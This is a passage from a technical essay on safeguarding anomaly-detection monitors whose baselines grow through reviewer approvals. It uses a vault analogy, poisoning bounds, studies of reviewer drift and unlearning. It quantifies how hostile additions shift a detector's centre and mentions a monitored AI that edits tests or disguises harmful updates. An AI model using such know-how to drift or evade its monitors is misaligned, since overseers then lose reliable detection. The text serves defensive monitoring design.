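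The ceiling applies to the average over many possible runs. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with a baseline of 100,000 cases, the displacement followed the formula closely. Chance matters more in a small baseline. When n is 100 and v is 5 percent, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.075 radii, which is more than the ceiling.

The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest case, although some of them will fall outside the boundary as it moves. The detector discards those, so they stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by limiting the false alarm rate. If the detector starts flagging more than a share α of honest cases, the operators return it to a safe earlier state. The ceiling then becomes

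[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)],

provided that honest cases are spread symmetrically along the direction of movement. With v at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this gives 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested how far an intruder would need to move the baseline, using 2,950 ordinary web requests from ten days of traffic at a German research institute and 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits. The baseline held 250 trusted requests, and each added case replaced the one most similar to it. When all the additions were hostile, replacing between 2 and 35 percent of the baseline was enough to get an exploit accepted.

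They then calculated the share of additions that an intruder would have to control if honest traffic continued. With a baseline of 1,000 requests, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the required share ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 percent. Simulations of the nearest and most distant exploits agreed with the formula. For the most distant exploit, the attack succeeded with a 16 percent share and failed with 14 percent. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6 percent and failed with 4.5 percent.

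These distances are so small that keeping every case would have added little protection, as the first row of the table shows. The volume of honest traffic protected the detector, since producing a tenth of all requests to a busy website is expensive. The vault may not have this protection. If one AI system produces every case the detector receives, the hostile share depends on how often that system tampers and how often reviewers miss it.

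### What changes when a reviewer can admit flagged cases

The detector described by Kloft and Laskov adds only cases that already lie inside its boundary, so no addition can be more than one radius from the centre. Review changes this model in two ways. The cases a reviewer approves lie more than one radius from the centre, because the detector flags only cases outside its boundary. The reviewer also rejects some hostile cases, which lowers v.

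Kloft and Laskov did not study this arrangement, and the following formula is an extension of their argument that does not appear in their paper. Suppose reviewers may approve cases up to R radii from the current centre, and the other assumptions stay the same. A hostile addition can now move the centre by R/n, while an honest one still pulls it back by D/n. The expected change is at most

[vR − (1 − v)D] / n,

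so the ceiling becomes

D = Rv/(1 − v).

Setting R = 1 gives the original result. Without honest traffic, the two worst-case limits are also multiplied by R, becoming R ln(1 + i/n) and Ri/n. If reviewers approve cases up to three radii away (R = 3), moving the centre by two radii takes about 0.95n hostile additions instead of 6.4n when the baseline keeps everything, and 0.67n instead of 2n when it replaces old cases.

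Review makes the centre safer only if it removes much of the tampering. When a detector updates itself and 5 percent of the additions are hostile, they can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. If reviewers admit cases three radii from the centre, they have to reduce the hostile share to 1.7 percent to keep the same limit. If they cannot recognise tampering and the share stays at 5 percent, the limit rises to 0.158 radii, which would have been enough to admit several of the web exploits.

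The vault's reviewers do much better than that in the earlier example, where about 0.11 percent of absorbed cases were tampered. With R = 3, the ceiling is about 0.003 radii. If reviewers cannot distinguish tampered cases from honest ones, the tampered share rises to 1 percent, but the ceiling is still only 0.03 radii. A run of mistaken approvals is therefore unlikely to move the centre of a large baseline far, unless tampering is common among the flagged cases. Detectors that use a memory bank are still at risk, because one approved case can be enough to admit its neighbours, however little the average moves.

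### When honest cases move the centre themselves

The ceiling depends on honest additions keeping their old average, and that assumption fails when absorption is most needed, because the baseline then lacks some normal activity. If the honest additions now average m radii from the original centre, measured in the same direction, the balance becomes

D = m + Rv/(1 − v).

Suppose one honest addition in ten is an inspection, which lies three radii from the original centre, and the other nine average out at the centre, so m is 0.3. If a theft disguised as an inspection lies in the same direction as the inspections, honest approvals alone, with no reviewer mistakes, have moved the centre 0.3 radii towards it. That is about a hundred times as far as the vault's 0.11 percent of tampered cases could move it. A theft in that direction, 1.25 radii from the original centre, used to raise an alarm and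 now passes.

The review loop can make this worse, because it adds only cases that the detector has flagged, and these all start outside the boundary. If the flagged cases scatter evenly in all directions, their average may still be close to the original centre. But if nearly all of them are inspections, the centre will eventually move most of the way towards them as they replace old cases, and ordinary nights will start to raise alarms. Adding some ordinary cases along with the approved ones would keep the average representative.

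Changing routines also make the limit on false alarms a weaker safeguard. Kloft and Laskov treat a rise in false alarms as a possible sign that somebody is moving the centre, and suggest switching off updates when it happens. The vault's operators usually absorb more cases when false alarms rise. If they respond to every rise that way, they will move the baseline again even when the rise is a sign that it has already moved too far. To tell the difference, they would have to check whether the new alarms come from new routines or from old ones that the detector used to accept.

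### Reviewers who compare each case with the last one

The ceiling Rv/(1 − v) also assumes that reviewers measure from the current centre, so the range of cases they accept moves with the baseline. If they measured from the original centre, accepted hostile cases could never lie more than R radii from it, and the centre would settle at no more than Rv. The difference is trivial when few additions are hostile; with a 5 percent share and R = 3, the limits are 0.158 and 0.15 radii. But if every addition is hostile and new cases replace old ones, the centre can move without limit unless reviewers measure from the original centre, which keeps it within three radii.

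People adjust their standards to match their earlier decisions. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan compares the losses of the NASA space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger was lost, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Insulating foam had struck shuttles long before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. Engineers and managers knew about both problems for years. After each safe return, they became more confident that they understood the problem, and flying with it became normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

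She explains why the warnings did not stop it. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage often preceded one with less damage or none, which suggested a repair had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually the damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as expected. The first decision to accept a problem set a precedent for later ones, and people who had publicly defended that decision found it harder to reverse.

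NASA had further reviewers in its Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels and encouraged participants to challenge one another. But the higher levels depended on the project groups for their evidence and analysis, so they ended up approving the pattern. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the criteria for these reviews often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". People often accepted the argument that a risk was safe to take because the shuttle had already flown with it.

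In the vault, this would encourage more approvals, especially of cases slightly beyond the last approved one. The five-minute inspection is approved because each reviewer looks at the additional 20 seconds and sees that nothing went wrong last time. Vaughan's evidence cannot show how often this happens, because she studied two accidents, and NASA flew every shuttle mission with anomalies in many parts, most of which did not destroy the shuttle. Her account does show that this can happen without carelessness or secrecy, since the people involved followed the rules and knew the history of the problem.

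### Reviewers who see fewer bad cases

Experiments on human judgment have found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change persisted when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered money to the most consistent.

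In the experiment closest to reviewing cases for a trusted baseline, 84 students acting as an ethics board approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Outside raters had already judged how ethical each proposal was. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and those students began rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. Students who saw a constant share did not show this change.

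Reviewers who reacted like these students would approve fewer flagged cases as tampering became rarer. In the signal detection model used earlier, lowering the criterion by 0.75 would cut the approval rate from 95 to about 81 percent for benign cases and from 10 to about 2 percent for tampered ones. The size of this shift is an assumption, since Levari and colleagues did not measure it on this scale. If 1 percent of flagged cases are tampered, the tampered share of cases added to the baseline would fall from 0.11 to about 0.03 percent. But the reviewer would reject about 180 of 990 benign cases instead of 50, so the baseline would stay incomplete and similar cases would keep raising alarms.

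This seems to contradict the studies in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that both effects can occur with the same dots. When they reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent, people called fewer dots blue if they were told after each answer whether they had been right, and more if they weren't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same.

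Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and correct for it. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms, and become more reluctant to answer "blue". The effect of feedback can also last. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just practised with rare targets and feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

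The vault's reviewers get little feedback on approvals, which would favour the shift towards fewer approvals. But they may hear about wrong rejections, because the insurer will complain if they reject an honest inspection, while a thief will keep quiet about an approved swap. That one-sided feedback could push them back towards approving. Lyu and colleagues did not test incomplete feedback. They suggest mixing cases with known answers into experts' work and telling them at once whether they were right, but nobody knows yet how well this would keep a reviewer's standard steady.

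Adding cases to the baseline also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 flagged cases are tampered, and adding routines to the baseline then prevents 800 of the harmless alarms. If all 10 tampered cases are still flagged, they make up 5 percent of flagged cases instead of 1 percent. Levari and colleagues also tested an increase in the share of blue dots, from 6 to 50 percent, and people became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. If reviewers without feedback responded the same way to the much smaller change in the vault, they would approve more of the remaining doubtful cases.

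The shuttle accidents and the experiments also differ in that NASA's engineers were judging the return of a problem they had already accepted, while the students were judging ambiguous proposals they had not seen before. The same group of reviewers could therefore show both shifts. They might approve a longer inspection because the last one was fine, and in the same week reject a harmless new cleaning routine because it looks odd. The baseline would then keep moving in the direction of earlier approvals without covering the new routines that operators wanted to add.

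## Rules for admitting, testing and withdrawing cases

Each approval can look reasonable and still make the next theft harder to detect, so operators need rules that do not depend on a reviewer noticing the cumulative effect. No study described here tests a complete set of such rules. Experiments support some of the rules, but the only argument for the others is the failures they are meant to prevent.

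Suppose that in the vault's sixth month the insurer orders a cleaning. A guard carries the diamond to a bench outside the camera's view, a technician cleans it, and the guard puts it back after four minutes. The detector scores the case 9, above the threshold of 6. The operators want later cleanings to pass without an alarm.

### Deciding whether to admit the case

Closing an alarm and adding the case to the baseline should be separate decisions, because only adding the case can make the detector miss later thefts of the same kind. Operators can close most alarms after an ordinary review and keep stricter checks for the few cases they want to add.

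Footage and sensor readings should never be enough to admit those cases, because a successful thief controls both. The reviewer telephones the insurer, using a number from the original contract, and an appraiser chosen by the operators tests the stone. These checks add a fee and a delay, and some harmless cases will stay out of the baseline because no independent evidence exists for them. The requirement for independent evidence follows from the odds formula for contamination.

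A second reviewer should see different evidence and not know the first reviewer's decision. One might check the insurer's order while the other examines the appraiser's result. This guards against a single forged document fooling both. It also takes more time and keeps out some harmless cases that only one reviewer approves. Support for this rule is indirect and comes from the arithmetic of shared errors and from experiments on visual search.

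Reviewers also need to be able to answer "undecided". Suppose 100 flagged cases are unclear and five of them are tampered. If reviewers have to choose and they approve all 100, the five tampered cases enter the baseline. Marking all 100 undecided keeps those five out, but it also keeps out the 95 harmless cases, so similar ones continue to raise alarms. An undecided case should not change the baseline, the threshold or the monitored model's training data, and it should not be approved automatically when a deadline passes. None of the trials described earlier tested this option.

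Operators should also limit how much one approval covers. In the one-dimensional example, adding the value 6 to a nearest-neighbour detector made it accept everything from 5.5 to 6.5. If each approved case covers only 0.1 on either side, the detector accepts 5.9 to 6.1, and covering the original range takes five approvals instead of one. With three features that vary independently, covering the same range in each takes 125 approvals (5³). A tight limit can therefore make absorption almost useless when harmless cases vary in many ways. The novelty gate doesn't solve this, because it leaves out familiar patches and admits unusual ones.

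A Gaussian detector cannot limit an approval to similar cases, because adding the approved case to the baseline widens the fitted spread in both directions. Operators could instead leave the original mean and covariance unchanged and keep approved cases in a separate list. A new case would pass if it scored below the threshold on the original baseline or lay very close to a listed case. Operators could then easily withdraw an approval by removing the case from the list. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a mechanistic detector.

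### Testing the update before using it

The operators next build a candidate baseline that includes the cleaning, while the current one stays in use. They test both on harmless cases and known tampering cases that they never add to a baseline. They may have to stage the tampering themselves. They also score every test case with the frozen core, which they store where nobody who approves cases can change it.

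The table gives an invented example with a threshold of 6. In one of the staged thefts, the technician swaps the diamond for a fake at the bench.

| Measure | Frozen core | Current baseline | Cleaning added | Cleaning added, narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 200 harmless cases | 46 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Missed cases among 20 staged thefts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the swap at the bench | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.9 |

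Adding the cleaning to the baseline cuts false alarms from 24 to 9 and total errors from 24 to 10. The update would look better on a test that only counted errors, but the operators reject it because the swap now scores 5.7 and would pass without review. They then try a narrower version that covers a cleaning only if a scale under the bench continuously registers the stone's weight. This version flags the swap again but raises six more false alarms than the first update.

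If the operators keep revising an update until it passes the same 20 thefts, they will fit it to those thefts, so they should hold some staged cases back for a final test. The tests should also include diluted or partial tampering, because the contaminated query detector described earlier still caught every window of pure attack traffic after its performance on diluted attacks had halved.

*Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows how much damage an update can do when nobody checks for missed cases. The detector learned from 4,855 normal sequences of messages from a data-storage system. In testing, it raised 877 false alarms and missed 922 of 16,838 anomalies. Retraining it with the false alarms added to its normal data cut false alarms to 21 but increased missed anomalies to 2,236, even though the added cases really were normal. The fall in false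 alarms is also partly misleading, because the final test included the cases the detector had just learned.

Comparing the candidate only with the current baseline would not stop a gradual decline. Suppose each update lowers the swap's score by 0.5, and the operators allow a loss of up to 0.6 per update. Seven updates would all pass the test while lowering the score from 9.1 to 5.6. If the operators also limit the total loss to 1.5 points from the frozen core's score, they refuse the fourth update, which would lower the swap's score to 7.1.

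Liu and colleagues recommend trusted seed data, controlled updates and checks on recent held-out data for their query detector, but they did not test these measures. The frozen core is also limited because it contains any tampering that nobody noticed at the start.

Testing delays every update. Abbas and colleagues designed their factory loop so that corrections take effect immediately, because correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks or months of escalation, retraining and revalidation. Scoring 220 stored cases should be much quicker, but staging convincing thefts may take as long.

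### Why known cases cannot clear unknown tampering

Catching all 20 staged thefts is weak evidence that a detector has a low miss rate. A detector that misses 14 percent of thefts would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 percent or more with the same confidence takes about 300 staged thefts without a miss.

More staged thefts help only with the kinds of theft they represent. Let q be the share of real tampering that belongs to known kinds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates for known and unknown kinds. The overall miss rate is

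q m₁ + (1 − q) m₂.

The test estimates only m₁, and the operators don't know q. Even if they knew that q was 80 percent and m₁ was zero, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent.

A mistaken approval makes this worse because it mainly weakens detection of the same kind of tampering, as in the backdoor tests by Keenan and colleagues. If reviewers approve a kind of theft because they don't recognise it, the operators' tests probably don't include an example of it. The detector can then stop flagging that theft and still pass every test.

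An attacker can also adapt a known method. Liu and colleagues tested attack queries that were chosen to resemble normal traffic and made up 5 percent of each window. Detection fell from 84 percent for the original attack to 70 percent for one adapted version, but the adaptation also reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copied model from 76 to 67 percent. When attack queries made up 10 percent of each window, the detector still caught every window.

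The operators can narrow the gap by staging a dishonest version of each routine they add to the baseline, as they did with the swap at the bench. For example, if reviewers approve a coding model's solution that edits a test file because the old test was wrong, the matching tampering case would edit the same file to make a broken program pass. The set of tampering cases then grows with the baseline, but it still depends on people imagining what the AI system might do.

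### Waiting before trusting a case

If the narrower update passes, the operators can give the cleaning provisional status for three months and, during that time, review a set share of the cases that pass only because of it. Later evidence may then expose a mistaken approval before the case becomes a permanent part of the baseline. The drawback is that reviewers still spend time on some harmless cleanings.

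Factory control charts use a related kind of delay. They plot a measurement, such as the width of a part, and raise an alarm when it crosses limits calculated from earlier parts. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (2022) describes the same dilemma that absorption poses. Updating the limits reduces the uncertainty left by a limited starting sample, but updating them with measurements from a fault the chart missed can make the chart less reliable.

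Capizzi and Masarotto (2019), in *CautiousLearning*, provide software for charts that delay these updates. The charts start from the mean and standard deviation of a reference sample. At observation i, the software of Capizzi and Masarotto uses the mean, standard deviation and critical value

μ̂(i − dᵢ), σ̂(i − dᵢ) and L(i − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is a delay that can change from one observation to the next. The most recent dᵢ observations do not affect the limits.

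Suppose the reference sample has 100 values with a mean of 0, and a fault then raises the process mean to 1. If the chart updates immediately and no alarm sounds, its mean reaches 0.2 after 25 faulty values, so the fault appears to be only 0.8 units. If updates are delayed by 25 observations, the chart's mean remains 0 and the fault appears at its full size. This gives charts that accumulate evidence over several observations more time to detect it. If the fault continues beyond the delay without an alarm, faulty values start to enter the reference sample.

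The same delay can be used for the vault, but it can't be expected to give the same protection. Waiting helps on a control chart because a lasting fault keeps producing unusual measurements. A convincing fake does not, so the delay is useful only if somebody collects new evidence during it. Capizzi and Masarotto's method also guarantees only a limit on false alarms while the process is working properly, not a limit on missed thefts.

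### Expiry and checks on cases that pass

An approval should expire when its reason no longer holds. For the cleaning, the reviewer might record that the approval lasts while the insurer requires cleanings, and that somebody must confirm the requirement every 15 months. This interval should be longer than the gap between normal cleanings, so that approval of a rare but valid routine does not expire before the routine recurs.

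When a case's expiry date arrives, the operators should remove the case from the active baseline until a reviewer confirms it, but keep its record. With 600 approved cases and a one-year limit, reviewers would need to confirm about 50 cases a month. Confirming 20 routines instead of 600 individual cases would take less work, but one mistaken confirmation would renew many approvals. The handwritten security exclusions described earlier show why an expiry date is useful, but not which interval works best.

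Reviewers have to examine some cases that raised no alarm, because expiry will not expose a theft that still has a plausible reason attached. Suppose 10,000 cases pass each month and reviewers can check 100 at random. Each theft then has a 1 percent chance of being selected. If a thief uses the same method 91 times, as in the earlier example, there is about a 60 percent chance that reviewers will select at least one of the thefts.

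Reviewers can use the frozen core to direct these checks. Suppose it would flag 500 of the 10,000 cases, and those 500 pass only because of later approvals. If reviewers check 80 of the 500 and 20 of the other 9,500, a theft among the 500 has a 16 percent chance of being checked. A theft that the frozen core would also pass has only about a 0.2 percent chance, compared with 1 percent if all 100 cases were chosen at random. Reviewers should therefore keep checking some of the other cases, and they need to account for the different chances of selection when they estimate how many thefts pass.

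Selecting a theft is not the same as recognising it, so these checks need independent evidence too, which makes each one expensive.

### Withdrawing an approval and what followed from it

In the tenth month, the operators learn that the technician at the first cleaning stole the diamond with the appraiser's help. They have to withdraw the approval. For a Gaussian baseline with N cases and mean μ′, they can remove the cleaning's features a exactly:

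μ = (Nμ′ − a)/(N − 1),

Σ = [N/(N − 1)] Σ′ − (1/N)(a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ.

Here Σ′ is the covariance before the removal, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance after it. This assumes that the operators added the case once, with ordinary weight.

A memory bank is harder to repair because deleting the stolen cleaning's patches does not restore the entries that the program discarded at random to make room for them. If the bank used the novelty gate, the program may also have left out patches from later honest cleanings because the deleted ones already covered them. The safest method is to start from the frozen core and re-add the remaining approvals in their original order.

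Removing the case from the baseline does not undo the decisions that depended on it. Suppose the reviewer of a second cleaning cited the first as a precedent, while the reviewer of a third had independent evidence. The operators should suspend the second approval and recheck the third. They should also use the repaired baseline to rescore every case that has passed since the sixth month, and review any that it flags. They can do this only if each approval record also includes the baseline version and any earlier approvals the reviewer relied on. Keeping these records takes storage and reviewers' time even if nobody ever needs them.

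*X-WAD* (2026) supports searching for related cases. Its researchers identified patterns in website attacks that their detector had missed, found the same patterns in many samples labelled as normal, and relabelled those samples as attacks. This probably mislabelled some harmless samples. They accept that risk because operators can see and examine a false alarm, whereas a missed attack can train the detector to ignore similar ones.

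Operators have fewer options if they cannot tell which approvals were wrong. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that existing cleaning methods still fail for detectors trained without labels, and that some common detectors memorise the abnormal cases in their training data. Patra and Ben Taieb instead leave the contaminated detector unchanged and combine its output with other evidence gathered when each new case arrives. Their method needs neither the training data nor an estimate of the contamination. In the vault, though, this evidence would have to come from something the thief had not also manipulated.

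### Unlearning

A neural network doesn't store its normal cases separately, so operators cannot delete one. They can retrain the network without it, but this is slow. Du and colleagues developed a faster correction, called unlearning, for detectors that learn to predict normal events. These detectors raise an alarm when the loss L(x) = −log Pr(x) is high, meaning that the detector assigned event x a low probability. Training lowers the loss on normal events, while unlearning raises it on an anomaly that the detector missed.

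Raising the loss without limit can make the detector treat everything as abnormal. Du and colleagues therefore minimise

max(0, B − L(x)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The first term stops raising the loss once it reaches a bound B, set at about twice the alarm threshold. The second term keeps important parameters near their old values θᵢ*, as in OWAD's update. Its weights wᵢ are based on a small memory of earlier cases, and λ sets its overall strength.

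The size of each unlearning step also matters. In one test, when Du and colleagues unlearned missed anomalies with the step size from the original training, the detector flagged 552,654 of the 553,366 normal sequences. With steps 1 percent as large, missed anomalies fell from 575 to 5, while false alarms rose from 1,268 to 3,427.

The full method also learns from false alarms. In the test where retraining had increased missed anomalies to 2,236, the full method missed 32 and raised 157 false alarms, though these counts again include cases the detector had already learned from. Each correction took about a second, compared with 29 minutes for retraining. In a fairer test, Du and colleagues scored each case before using its label, and the method raised 217 false alarms and missed 216 anomalies.

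Both tests assume that an expert reports every mistake immediately, including missed anomalies, but the vault's operators would learn of most missed thefts late or never. Du and colleagues also consider deliberate corruption unlikely, because the people who supply the labels use the detector themselves and have no reason to damage it. But an honest reviewer can supply a wrong label if a thief has staged the evidence.

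Han and colleagues later tested the method on supercomputer logs spanning 214 days, whereas the logs used by Du and colleagues covered two days. With labels for 30 percent of new cases, one update reduced missed anomalies in the first test period from 135 to 105 but increased false alarms from 2,404 to 3,350. Two periods later, without another update, the updated detector missed 26 anomalies instead of 39 and raised 7,369 false alarms instead of 6,585. Han and colleagues argue that correcting individual mistakes fixes similar ones but doesn't adapt the detector to overall changes in normal activity.

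*Machine learning and unlearning for IoT anomaly detection* (Fan, 2023) proposes another method, ViFLa, for quickly updating detectors that protect internet-connected devices. ViFLa divides the training data into groups. If a vault detector kept approved cases in their own groups, withdrawing a case might affect less of the model.

Du and colleagues note that their method differs from unlearning in the older sense, which removes the influence of cases already in the training data. After mistakenly approving a theft, the vault's operators need the detector both to flag that theft and to lose whatever else it learned from treating it as normal. Raising the loss on that one case makes the detector flag it but doesn't guarantee that the other effects are removed, so the operators should rerun the staged thefts after every correction.

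### Agreeing on changes in advance

Operators under pressure from alarms may be tempted to relax their rules one case at a time. Medical-device regulation offers a way to settle the rules in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024), the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each.

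According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. King & Spalding's *FDA publishes final predetermined change control plan guidance* describes a separate draft from August 2024, under which similar plans may also apply to devices without AI.

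The vault's operators could agree on a similar plan with the insurer. It might let them add inspections of up to 90 seconds to the baseline if an independent appraiser tests the stone and the detector still catches every staged theft it caught before. In the earlier example, inspections grew from one minute to five in steps of 20 seconds. The operators could add the 80-second inspection but would need a new agreement for the 100-second one. The reviewer could no longer extend the limit by comparing each inspection with the last.

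The analogy is weaker for routines that nobody expected. A manufacturer can describe its planned changes, but the operators could not have planned for the cleaning before the insurer ordered it. An unexpected routine would need a separate, slower decision. A manufacturer can often check a device against later diagnoses, while the vault's operators may never have a reliable answer to check against. Neither the FDA's plans nor control charts are designed mainly for a monitored system that tries to make a harmful update look safe.

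### How far the baseline may move

The plan also needs a limit on total baseline drift, because updates that each pass their tests can still add up to a large change. For a Gaussian detector, the operators can measure how far the mean has moved from that of the frozen core. This distance is a poor measure of drift in a memory bank, so its operators could instead count the test cases that the frozen core flags but the grown baseline passes. A limit on either measure stops slow changes that the tests of individual updates miss, but it also blocks some legitimate changes.

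Sometimes no limit can separate honest changes from disguised thefts. In the earlier example, honest inspections moved the centre by 0.3 radii, and a theft disguised as an inspection passed once the centre had moved 0.25. The limit would have to be below 0.25 to keep flagging the theft, but at least 0.3 to absorb the inspections fully. The operators need a feature that distinguishes inspections from thefts, or a separate baseline for inspection days. Otherwise they have to choose between more false alarms and more missed thefts.

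Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Cautious learning*, describe fixed and continually updated control charts as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed chart needs a large starting sample to detect shifts well. The vault's operators can collect a larger sample, but it will still show the vault before the insurer ordered cleanings.

When the limit blocks a change that the operators believe is real, they can build a new frozen core from recent cases, each supported by independent evidence. This resets the measured drift to zero, so doing it often would help a patient thief. The operators can also keep testing updates against the old core, but it will flag more harmless cases as the vault's routines change, and someone will eventually have to decide which of its alarms still matter.
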